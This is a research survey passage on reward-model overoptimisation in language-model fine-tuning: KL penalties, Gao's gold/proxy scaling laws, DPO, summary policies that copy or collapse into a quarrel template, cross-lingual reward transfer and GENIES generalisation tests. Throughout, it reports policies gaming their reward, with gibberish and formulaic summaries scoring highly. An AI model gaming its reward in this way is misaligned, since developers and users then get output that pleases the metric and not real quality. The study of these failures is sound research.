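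More recent work is less optimistic about the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that cannot represent the best policy exactly. When β is small, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training tends towards mode collapse, in which the policy produces only a narrow part of what it could. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On this view the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the three groups in the table counted as the outcomes, weddings would still make up two-thirds of the output, because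 the reward model overrates them.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The penalty uses KL(π, ρ), which averages over text the policy writes, so it is not very sensitive to text the policy has stopped writing. KL(ρ, π) averages over the reference model's text, so it detects those losses. At β = 0.2 in the toy example, the first is 6.8 nats and the second 11.1. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during reinforcement learning and found that a larger β sharply reduced the first, while the second fell much more slowly. The penalty still preserved some variety in the model's output in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), though it lowered training accuracy. Without it, variety kept declining. Most of this work concerns reasoning or planning problems with checkable answers, so applying it to stories is an inference.

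### Why some overoptimised text is gibberish

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on the Amazon-review reward with no KL penalty. One of their prompts describes a woman's love for a man, and another is about whether someone might have escaped an exploding aircraft. The policy continued both with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The review classifier gave this policy's text an average score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of a positive review.

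The team then tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varied output. The text did become more varied, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", but it was still gibberish and scored just as high. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* explains why the bonus could not replace the penalty:

−KL(π, ρ) = H(π) + average of log ρ(y|x) over the policy's responses

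H(π) is the entropy, which measures how varied the policy's output is. The other term rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. An entropy bonus supplies only H(π), so the best policy becomes π ∝ exp(r/β), as if every string of tokens had started out equally likely, and the formula has no term that favours English.

The wedding stories were fluent because such stories, though rare in fiction, are far more probable than gibberish under the reference model. Twenty-four tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 have a probability of about e⁻²⁶⁰. Suppose, more generously, that one high-scoring string of gibberish has a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰ under the reference model and a score of 8, while weddings keep their probability of 0.001 (e⁻⁶·⁹) and their score of 4. The best policy favours gibberish only if its four extra points, divided by β, exceed the difference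 of 143 nats in log probability, which requires β to be below about 0.03. Weddings dominate other happy text when β is 0.38 or lower, so between those two values the best policy writes fluent text about weddings.

By this reasoning, something was still keeping the wedding policy's text close to ordinary fiction. There may have been a weak KL penalty, or training may have stopped before the text broke down. The model trained with the sign-flip bug also wrote fluent text, because the KL penalty still worked.

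Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence for a 124-million-parameter policy trained on the Amazon-review reward. As they let the policy move further from the reference model, its reward rose and its samples became less natural. The reward was still rising at divergences too large for the team to estimate the best possible policy. They made those estimates by sampling continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). The number of samples needed grows roughly as e to the power of the KL divergence, from about 22,000 at 10 nats to about 485 million at 20.

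This curve cannot reveal errors in the reward model, because the classifier's score was the target by definition. The policy got better at what the researchers had specified, but its writing got worse because the classifier didn't measure writing quality.

### Overoptimisation measured against a "gold" reward model

Tracking overoptimisation with human judgements at every stage of training would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to score pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, which produced 100,000 artificial preference labels. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then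 optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each experiment, the curves were:

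best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The initial policy's gold score is set to zero. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

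Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to distribution shift. For example, a proxy may learn from its training labels that longer answers are better, and continue to reward length in answers much longer than any in its training data. An exaggerated score for weddings would be a similar error if the labels contained few wedding scenes. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for high noise values. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

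More labels and larger reward models both helped:

- With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Four passes through the same labels brought no improvement over one, while four times as many labels did.
- Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

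A larger policy didn't make overoptimisation worse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one started with a higher score and improved less.

More surprisingly, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty could have kept the sentiment policy from always ending at a wedding party, but it would not have produced better intermediate policies than a shorter run.

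Collecting fresh labels during training should help more. Suppose developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it. In the wedding case, fresh labels would help only if labellers preferred a different happy story to another wedding.

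The gold model, like the proxy, scores each response separately, so a policy that wrote a cheerful wedding for every prompt could get a high gold score if each wedding was well written. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. If labellers choose responses that merely look good, the gold model learns to give such responses high scores, and the experiment counts those scores as real quality.

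### How the gain depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M preference labels and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

The reasoning is similar to that for best-of-n sampling. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of n responses is, on average, about s·√(2 log n) above the mean. A policy with a KL limit of K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. But M labels cover at most 2M responses, and the policy cannot reliably pick good responses without information about them. The lower of these two limits determines the gain. Developers should therefore allow the KL divergence to grow with the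 logarithm of the number of labels. With 20,000 labels instead of 5,000, the KL limit should be only log 4, or about 1.4, nats higher.

This fits the 2019 style experiments rather well. If all the labelled responses are relevant to every prompt, the formula predicts that quadrupling the labels from 5,000 to 20,000 raises the gain by about 8%. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers saw no clear improvement with the extra labels.

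Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 labels. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The data show strongly diminishing returns but do not firmly establish the square root.

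The theory also assumes that the quality of each response is independent, so a label on one response gives no information about another that no one has compared. It represents everything a reward model learns about new text with a single factor for how many labelled responses suit a given prompt. Real reward models do generalise, as the work on sentiment directions suggests. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses by the exponential of their scores, so the rule still needs to be tested with human labels and a trained policy.

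### Sentiment in film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues also used positive sentiment to test DPO in a setting where the reward was known. They first trained GPT-2-large on film reviews from IMDb. The model then wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings of two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier compared every pair of continuations in each set, giving 150,000 labels. The team had started with a smaller language model and classifier, but found the model's text poor and the classifier's scores somewhat inaccurate.

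They did 22 training runs using several methods and different limits on drift from the reference model. Every 100 training steps, they recorded the average classifier score and the KL divergence. DPO had the highest score at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score instead of a reward model learned from the labels. That version of PPO had no reward-model errors to exploit, so its lower score must have come from the training algorithm.

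The test shows that DPO is an efficient way to raise a classifier's score. It is weaker evidence of the quality of the reviews, because the same classifier supplied the labels and judged the results. The published comparison also doesn't measure repetition, so a policy whose reviews praised every film for the same reason could score well, just as the wedding policy scored well on its own reward.

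Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight late decline in a dialogue experiment and left open whether DPO suffers from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does, even though it has no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by OpenAI's GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models, and those kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for response length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

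## Summary preferences learned on Reddit and applied to news and other languages

A summary is harder to judge than a happy line of fiction because it has to be accurate, clear and complete. For their second pair of tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had a GPT-2 policy summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They cut each text to 500 tokens and limited each summary to 75. Each task had its own reward model and up to 60,000 preference labels, twelve times as many as the style tasks needed.

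### The 2019 summarisers learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues found that the policies trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the policies' summaries for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

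The researchers told labellers that a summary was bad if it included information missing from the text, but didn't discourage copying. A copied sentence is usually true, while GPT-2's paraphrases often swapped names or joined unrelated facts. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and counted how many made only supported statements.

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
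|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then on preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on preferences only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Accuracy explains why labellers preferred copied text to GPT-2's own paraphrases, but it explains less convincingly why they rejected summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying because they could spot a copied sentence at a glance, whereas checking a paraphrase meant reading the article.

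This fits the agreement rates on Reddit posts, where two labellers picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, but a labeller and an author did so only 38% of the time.

The policies copied selectively. They reused the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so this selectivity may not have come from the preference labels.

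Collecting labels during training seemed to help with summaries, although it had made no clear difference to happy or descriptive stories. The policy trained on online labels beat the one trained on offline labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. These gaps may be partly noise, since a policy trained on 30,000 labels also beat the 60,000-label policy on 60% of Reddit posts. Online collection also made quality control harder, and the team failed to notice and penalise the copying.

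### Closer work with labellers in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tried to fix the labelling. They collected labels in large batches so that they had time to check the work between rounds. According to OpenAI, the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they gained nothing by rushing. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguous wording. They received regular feedback and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. On a test set, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

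The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, asking labellers how well each summary would inform someone who could not read the post. The models had the same design as OpenAI's GPT-3, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. The team first trained them to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, then used these supervised models as the reference models for preference training.

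Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger policy's summaries were preferred about 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. Labellers tended to favour longer summaries, a bias that also appears in later chat models, and the policies learned to write up to the length limit.

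This time preference training did not make the model copy more. In the larger policy's summaries, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model it started from. Better labelling may not be the only reason, because in 2019 policies that began from a supervised model also copied far less than those that did not, lifting whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news.

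### Writing summaries of news

The team then had the Reddit-trained policies summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, with no further training. Labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7, because the Reddit-trained policies wrote much shorter summaries than models trained on news, which made direct comparisons difficult. The table gives average ratings for overall quality. All the models have 6.7 billion parameters except T5, a Google model with 11 billion.

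| Source of the news summary | Rating | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model trained on Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| Pretrained model shown example summaries | 4.60 | 142 |
| Policy trained on Reddit preferences | 5.25 | 175 |
| Supervised model trained on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written references | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5 trained on news summaries | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

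The best evidence of transfer is the gap between the supervised Reddit model and the policy. Both were trained on the same user-written summaries, but the policy was then trained with the Reddit reward model, which raised its rating on news by 0.84 points. Imitating Reddit summaries apparently did not help by itself, since the supervised model scored slightly below the pretrained one.

Part of the gain came from length, because the policy's summaries were 48 characters longer. The team estimated that the rating rose with length by 0.38 points per 100 characters for the supervised model and 0.87 for the policy. Length accounts for between a fifth and a half of the improvement, depending on which estimate is used.

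One article was about a family that police removed from a plane at Tel Aviv's airport after their toddler would not sit still. The supervised Reddit model's summary said the family had to leave because the girl was unhappy about being moved to their laps, and it scored 4 out of 7. The policy's summary also included the alleged security breach, the parents' defence and the airline's statement that the action was justified, and it scored 6.

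OpenAI also reported that, with length controlled, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy rated higher than the human-written references. This result depends on which summaries one adjusts. By the team's estimate, lengthening the policy's summaries to 314 characters would raise their rating to about 6.5, well above the references. But this assumes that the trend continues far beyond the lengths the policy wrote, which had a standard deviation of only 30 characters. Shortening the references to 175 characters would lower their rating only to about 5.3, still slightly above the policy's 5.25.

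The reference summaries were also weak, so a policy can come close to their rating without summarising news especially well. They came from the "highlights" that news sites print beside an article, which are often written for readers who have already seen the headline. The researchers looked at 20 articles where labellers had rated the first three sentences at least three points above the reference. The reference left out a key point in 13 cases and included information missing from the article in 10.

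### Judging summaries of news

The team also tested whether the reward models could rank news summaries. It took pairs of summaries generated by the supervised news model and counted how often several methods ranked them the same way as labellers did. One method was ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Judge | Agreement with one labeller | Agreement with the majority of three or more |
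|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 66.9% | 74.5% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 66.5% | 80.0% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 64.8% | 82.5% |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 62.4% | 57.5% |
| ROUGE | 55.2% | 75.0% |

(The main text of Stiennon and colleagues gives the smaller reward model's agreement as 62.4%, but the detailed figures show that this number belongs to the length rule.)

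On news, the larger reward model agreed with a labeller as often as a second labeller did, but this overstates how well it transferred, because choosing the longer summary did nearly as well. The reward model beat this length rule by about 13 percentage points on comparable pairs of Reddit summaries, but by only four on news.

Single labellers are so inconsistent about news summaries that even a perfect judge could not agree with them much more often. Majority votes are less noisy. The length rule agreed with them less often than with single labellers, and the reward models agreed with them more often, which suggests that the models had learned more than a preference for length. But the evidence is weak, because few articles had enough votes and the standard errors for majority-vote agreement are six to eight percentage points. ROUGE's agreement jumped to 75%, which is another reason not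 to read much into the exact figures.

### What the reward model noticed and what it missed

The team also tested the reward models on summaries that people had deliberately changed. These tests used Reddit posts, so they show what the models learned, not how far it transferred.

In one test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wronged person became the wrongdoer. The model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. A rule based on length or shared vocabulary would be unlikely to do this, because the two versions use almost the same words.

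The models did worse when a good edit made the summary shorter. People preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the larger model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. In about 40% of cases, the larger model also scored a post's title printed twice higher than the title printed once.

On one Reddit forum, people describe embarrassing mistakes and do not ask for advice. The researchers added the irrelevant question "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of its posts. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time, while the larger model did so only about a quarter of the time. Most of the smaller model's training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, so it had presumably learned to reward such a question wherever it appeared.

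Heavy optimisation made these habits more common. The team trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with those written by Reddit users. Quality improved at first and then fell. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that labellers liked less.

OpenAI published a sample from the policy at the far end of this series, which was about 250 nats from its reference model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. A 28-year-old man had asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the rest was a complaint about the harm to his progress, with swearing and three question marks in a row.

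The eight printed samples all follow much the same template. Every one includes the phrase "negatively effecting", and six mention a compromise that somebody has tried or offered. One of those six is about a person who lost a job and lacks the motivation to look for another, although the poster's own summary mentions no compromise. The policy seems to have summarized every post as a quarrel with an unreasonable partner. Like the wedding stories, these summaries suggest a reward model that scored one kind of content highly regardless of the prompt. The policy still kept the rough gist of each post, probably because the reward model could detect summaries unrelated to their posts.

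The team did not repeat this experiment on news, so it is unknown whether quality would have started falling sooner there. It might have, because a reward that favours signs of a personal dispute could harm a summary of an election report more than a summary of a post about a flatmate.

### How general was the lesson?

OpenAI concluded that the models had "learned something more general about how to summarize text". About two-thirds of the training posts came from forums about relationships, dating and break-ups, mostly told in the first person. The news articles were more than twice as long and written in a very different style. A model that had learned only to summarize relationship posts should not have improved at summarizing news about airlines and solar-powered planes.

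But the task itself hardly changed. For both Reddit posts and news, the policy had to pick out the main facts and state them accurately in a few dozen words. Labellers judged the summaries by nearly the same criteria, though for news the team told labellers to care less about smooth sentences and about matching the purpose of the original. The models had also read news during pretraining, as OpenAI acknowledges, so they did not need to learn from the Reddit labels what a news story is or which details usually matter in one.

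The policy may mainly have learned to fit more of the important information into a short summary, which would help with almost any document. This narrower explanation fits the results at least as well. Ratings for overall quality rose and fell with ratings for coverage, and on Reddit, preference training had improved coverage more than any other rated quality. Learning to cover more is useful for summarising in general, but it gives little reason to expect the same reward model to judge a poem or an answer to a medical question well.

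The study compared the Reddit-trained policy with models that imitated news summaries, but not with a policy trained on labellers' choices between news summaries. The ratings therefore show that Reddit preferences helped, but not how much of the possible improvement they delivered. Researchers still use the same two datasets to test transfer. For example, *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, published in 2026, trains on Reddit summaries and tests out-of-distribution performance on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

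### The same labels in another language

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a public reward model on the Reddit comparisons from the 2020 study, using machine translations of the posts and summaries into French, Spanish and German. Translation changed the words but did not change the subject or the task, and they assumed that the original labels still held.

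| Language of the post | Language of the summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

When both the posts and the summaries were translated, the reward model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Most of the loss came from translating the summaries, which makes sense because the model compares two summaries of the same post. Poor translation may account for some of the loss, since it can obscure what made one summary better than the other.

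When the summaries were translated, the reward model's accuracy fell further than its confidence. LeVine and colleagues found that the average gap between the two rose from 14.5 to about 20 percentage points. They also replaced, inserted or deleted random English words. With a moderate number of changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, but with severe damage the drop in confidence caught up. A policy that drifts a moderate distance from the labelled text may therefore be training on incorrect scores in which the reward model is confident.

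Results also vary by subject. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports how reward models trained on English preferences from three Reddit forums performed on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Their accuracy ranged from 57% to 68%. Preference training raised accuracy over the base model by 9 to 17 percentage points for a forum where people explain things in simple terms, but by only 1 to 6 points for legal advice.

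### Training a policy with a foreign reward model

These tests only covered ranking. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) used a reward model trained on labels in one language to improve text in another. For summarisation, they used German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with labels that marked single summaries as good or bad. For dialogue, they used English, Spanish and Russian, with labels for the better of two replies. Each reward model was built from a language model already trained on text in many languages, so it could process other languages even though its labels came from only one.

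The team first trained a supervised model in the target language. It then either ran PPO against the reward model or used best-of-n sampling, keeping the highest-scoring of 64 drafts. Fluent speakers compared the results with the supervised model's text. The table shows the share of comparisons won by summarisation policies trained with PPO.

| Language of the reward model's labels | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
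|---|---|---|
| German | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| English | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Every policy beat the supervised model. Each figure comes from 250 comparisons and has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the results show that foreign reward models work but are too imprecise to rank them. In dialogue, a Spanish reward model helped to pick English replies that won 71.4% of comparisons, against 67.6% for an English one. An English reward model helped little with Spanish replies, which won only 52%. The dialogue figures are even less precise because they come from 100 comparisons each.

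To compare more languages, the team used two language models as judges, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Their judgments of summaries matched people's about as often as people's match each other's. The team tested 30 pairings of a reward model with a target language other than the one it was trained on. Under best-of-64 sampling, 26 of them improved on the supervised model, as judged by PaLM 2. The other four were Russian and Vietnamese reward models applied to German or English.

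Surprisingly, a reward model trained on another language often beat one trained on the target language. With best-of-64 sampling, the English reward model did better than the target-language one in all five other languages, according to both judges. For Russian summaries, with PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rate was 70.7% with the English reward model and 63.6% with the Russian one.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the foreign reward model's mistakes are harder to exploit. If the summaries that Russian labellers approved happened to contain a particular Russian phrase, a Russian reward model may learn to reward that phrase, and optimisation will then favour summaries that include it. An English reward model has not learned that shortcut, and its own shortcuts involve English phrases that rarely appear in Russian summaries. The features that both models reward are more likely to reflect real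 quality.

The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. When the team predicted each reward model's scores from a simple list of the words in the summary, the lists explained 65% of the variation for summaries in the model's own language and 63% for those in another, so models relied only slightly more on particular words in their own language. The team also translated the labels into the target language and trained new reward models on them. These had an average win rate of 57.5%, slightly below the 58.8% for foreign models trained on untranslated labels. That fits the explanation, although translation errors could have had the same effect.

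Differences in optimisation strength and in the number of labels may also have helped the foreign models. With PPO and the same penalty coefficient, the English policy moved 2.5 nats from its starting point under the Vietnamese reward model but 1.3 under the English one, so stronger optimisation may explain part of the Vietnamese model's higher win rate. Best-of-64 sampling avoids this problem because every reward model selects from 64 drafts. In that comparison, the English reward model still had more training data, with about 14,000 labels against fewer than 9,000 for each of the others. The amount of data cannot explain everything, because the Turkish reward model, with about 7,900 labels, also did better than the native models for German, Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese, though sometimes by very little.

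Across all the languages, a reward model's accuracy in a new language barely predicted how much it improved text there. On German labels, for example, the English reward model was right 62.2% of the time and the German one 71.0%. But when PaLM 2 compared German summaries, the English model's choices won 56.4% of comparisons and the German model's won 52.3%. One reason may be that a model can score higher on the accuracy test by learning the test labellers' habits, including habits that do not make a summary better.

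These results came from mild optimisation. The PPO policies moved less than five nats from their starting points, and the team saw no sign of overoptimisation. A reward model applied to a language it was not trained on might still fail under stronger optimisation, like that which produced the gymnastics summary, and its developers could struggle to spot the failures if they do not read the language.

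A transferred reward model also needs to be paired with a model that already writes competent summaries. When Wu and colleagues replaced the supervised examples in the target language with machine translations from English, best-of-64 summaries in all five languages lost to the original supervised model more often than they won. Much of the decline came from a mismatch in style, because the English examples included different kinds of articles. PPO was less affected in most languages.

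*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) studied implicit reward models, the kind that DPO produces. Preferences learned in English carried over to most other languages without new labels, but the benefit again depended heavily on how well the model already knew the language. The six languages in Wu and colleagues' summarisation study are all fairly well represented online. The team expects weaker transfer where people in different cultures would disagree about what makes a good answer, because a reward model trained in one language would apply its own labellers' standards to everyone else.

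## Sixty-nine tests of whether reward models carry over to new tasks

In the work on news and foreign languages, the reward models still judged much the same task, mostly summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI wanted to be a single model for almost any request a customer might type. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, and then ranked four to nine responses to each of many further prompts. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from the rankings, and PPO used its scores to train policies of up to 175 billion parameters. The prompts asked for stories, brainstorming, chat and facts, so one reward model had to score all these kinds of response.

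The team checked whether the reward model had merely learned the quirks of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6% for the fifth group and 72.4% for the four it had trained on. Two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, so the model had little room to improve. People who had labelled none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. But both groups were hired through the same companies, so this is weak evidence about readers with different tastes.

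### Requests in French and questions about code

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it involved programming. Yet when someone asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. When asked what a list in a short Python function was for, GPT-3 made up four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly.

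Ouyang and colleagues suggested that their models had generalised the notion of "following instructions". If so, developers could train on tasks that people can judge and expect good behaviour on other tasks. But the evidence was thin. The team chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred, and InstructGPT often replied in English to a request in another language. GPT-3 could also do the tasks in the examples with more careful prompting. Because InstructGPT had been trained to imitate written answers before any preference training, the examples can't show how much the reward model contributed. On a standard test of translation from French to English, preference training made the model worse. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

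A less welcome habit, hedging, also carried over. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. The team had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. On most prompts, a model that had learned to follow instructions would look the same as one that had learned several habits of well-liked answers.

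### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) set out to tell these apart. They built reward models from Meta's LLaMA language models, mainly the 30-billion-parameter version. Each example was an instruction with a better and a worse response. The team trained a reward model on about 650 examples from one dataset, the source, and counted how often it gave the better response the higher score on another, the target. They did this for 69 pairs of datasets and call each pair a distribution shift.

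Most of the labels came from how the team constructed the responses, not from people's choices. The worse response typically failed to follow the instruction. The tests therefore measure whether a reward model's standard for following instructions carries over to new tasks, and that standard is easier to check than a taste for vivid prose.

Clymer's post *Testbed evals* justifies using so many shifts on the grounds that developers will eventually want reward models to judge work that no person can check. Developers can't measure accuracy on that work, but they can measure it on shifts that are similar in some way, such as from easy puzzles to hard ones, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. Since nobody knows which similarities matter, a varied collection of shifts is safer than a single test.

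Raw accuracy can mislead in such comparisons. A reward model might do badly on Spanish because LLaMA read little Spanish in pretraining, and no choice of training labels would fix that. The team therefore divided accuracy by what the model could attain, and called the result elicitation:

elicitation = S / T

S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source. T is the accuracy on the target when the model trains on the target itself, using the best of several training methods. For some targets, the team measured T on a cleaned version without the misleading cue they had planted. After training on Python problems, the 30-billion-parameter model was 84% accurate on questions about US history. Its attainable accuracy there was about 97%, which gives an elicitation of 0.84/0.97, or 87%. (A caption in the appendix gives the accuracy as 90%.)

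An elicitation of 87% sounds better than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy and so an elicitation of 52%. Measured from chance, Python training delivered (84 − 50)/(97 − 50), or 72%, of the possible improvement. The team also calculated how much training added to an untrained baseline with accuracy Z:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

The baseline picks the response that the original LLaMA gives the higher average log probability per token. After training on Python, for example, the reward model scored 59% on questions that invite common misconceptions. The baseline scored 41% and the attainable accuracy was 94%, so the differential elicitation was 19%.

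### Good results on distant tasks

Six of the eight categories of shift were simply large changes. The team moved reward models between subjects, from easy questions to hard ones, from poor responses to better ones, and between languages or formats. A reward model trained on easy Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, reached about 75% on much harder ones. One trained on ordinary Python reached an elicitation of 96% on problems in an altered version of the language, which was a typical result for these shifts.

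The Spanish test is a rough check on InstructGPT's experience. A reward model trained on general instructions in English ranked Spanish responses correctly in between 80% and 90% of pairs, judging from the published elicitation figures. The test measures something the InstructGPT paper only illustrated, although for a reward model and not for a policy.

Part of the success on distant tasks may have come from how the team made the datasets. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to write the worse responses, which had to fail to follow the instruction but be hard to recognise as poor. In many of the datasets, ChatGPT wrote the worse responses but not the better ones. A reward model that learned to give lower scores to ChatGPT's style on Python problems could then do well on history questions without detecting whether a response followed the instruction.

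### Tests designed to expose the wrong lesson

In the remaining shifts, two rules would fit the labels in the source data but disagree on the target data. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that anyone who answered in capitals would receive $100. A reward model that had learned to check whether a response follows instructions should score "dog" above "DOG", but one that had learned to recognise what a typical person would do might not.

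The table shows six results for reward models trained on an unrelated subject. "Attainable" is the accuracy after training on the target.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Untrained baseline | Attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
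| Python | Requests for wrong answers | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Raven's matrices | Trick questions that tempt people into errors | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Raven's matrices | A test of sycophancy | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The reward model was close to guessing on these offers of money, and it remained so (about 50%) after training on a broad mixture of general instructions and exam questions. Clymer and colleagues describe the models as favouring disobedient responses when someone offers $100, but this is true of only about half the pairs. That is a poor result when 92% was attainable, but it shows that the models failed to learn the rule, not that they learned to favour bribes.

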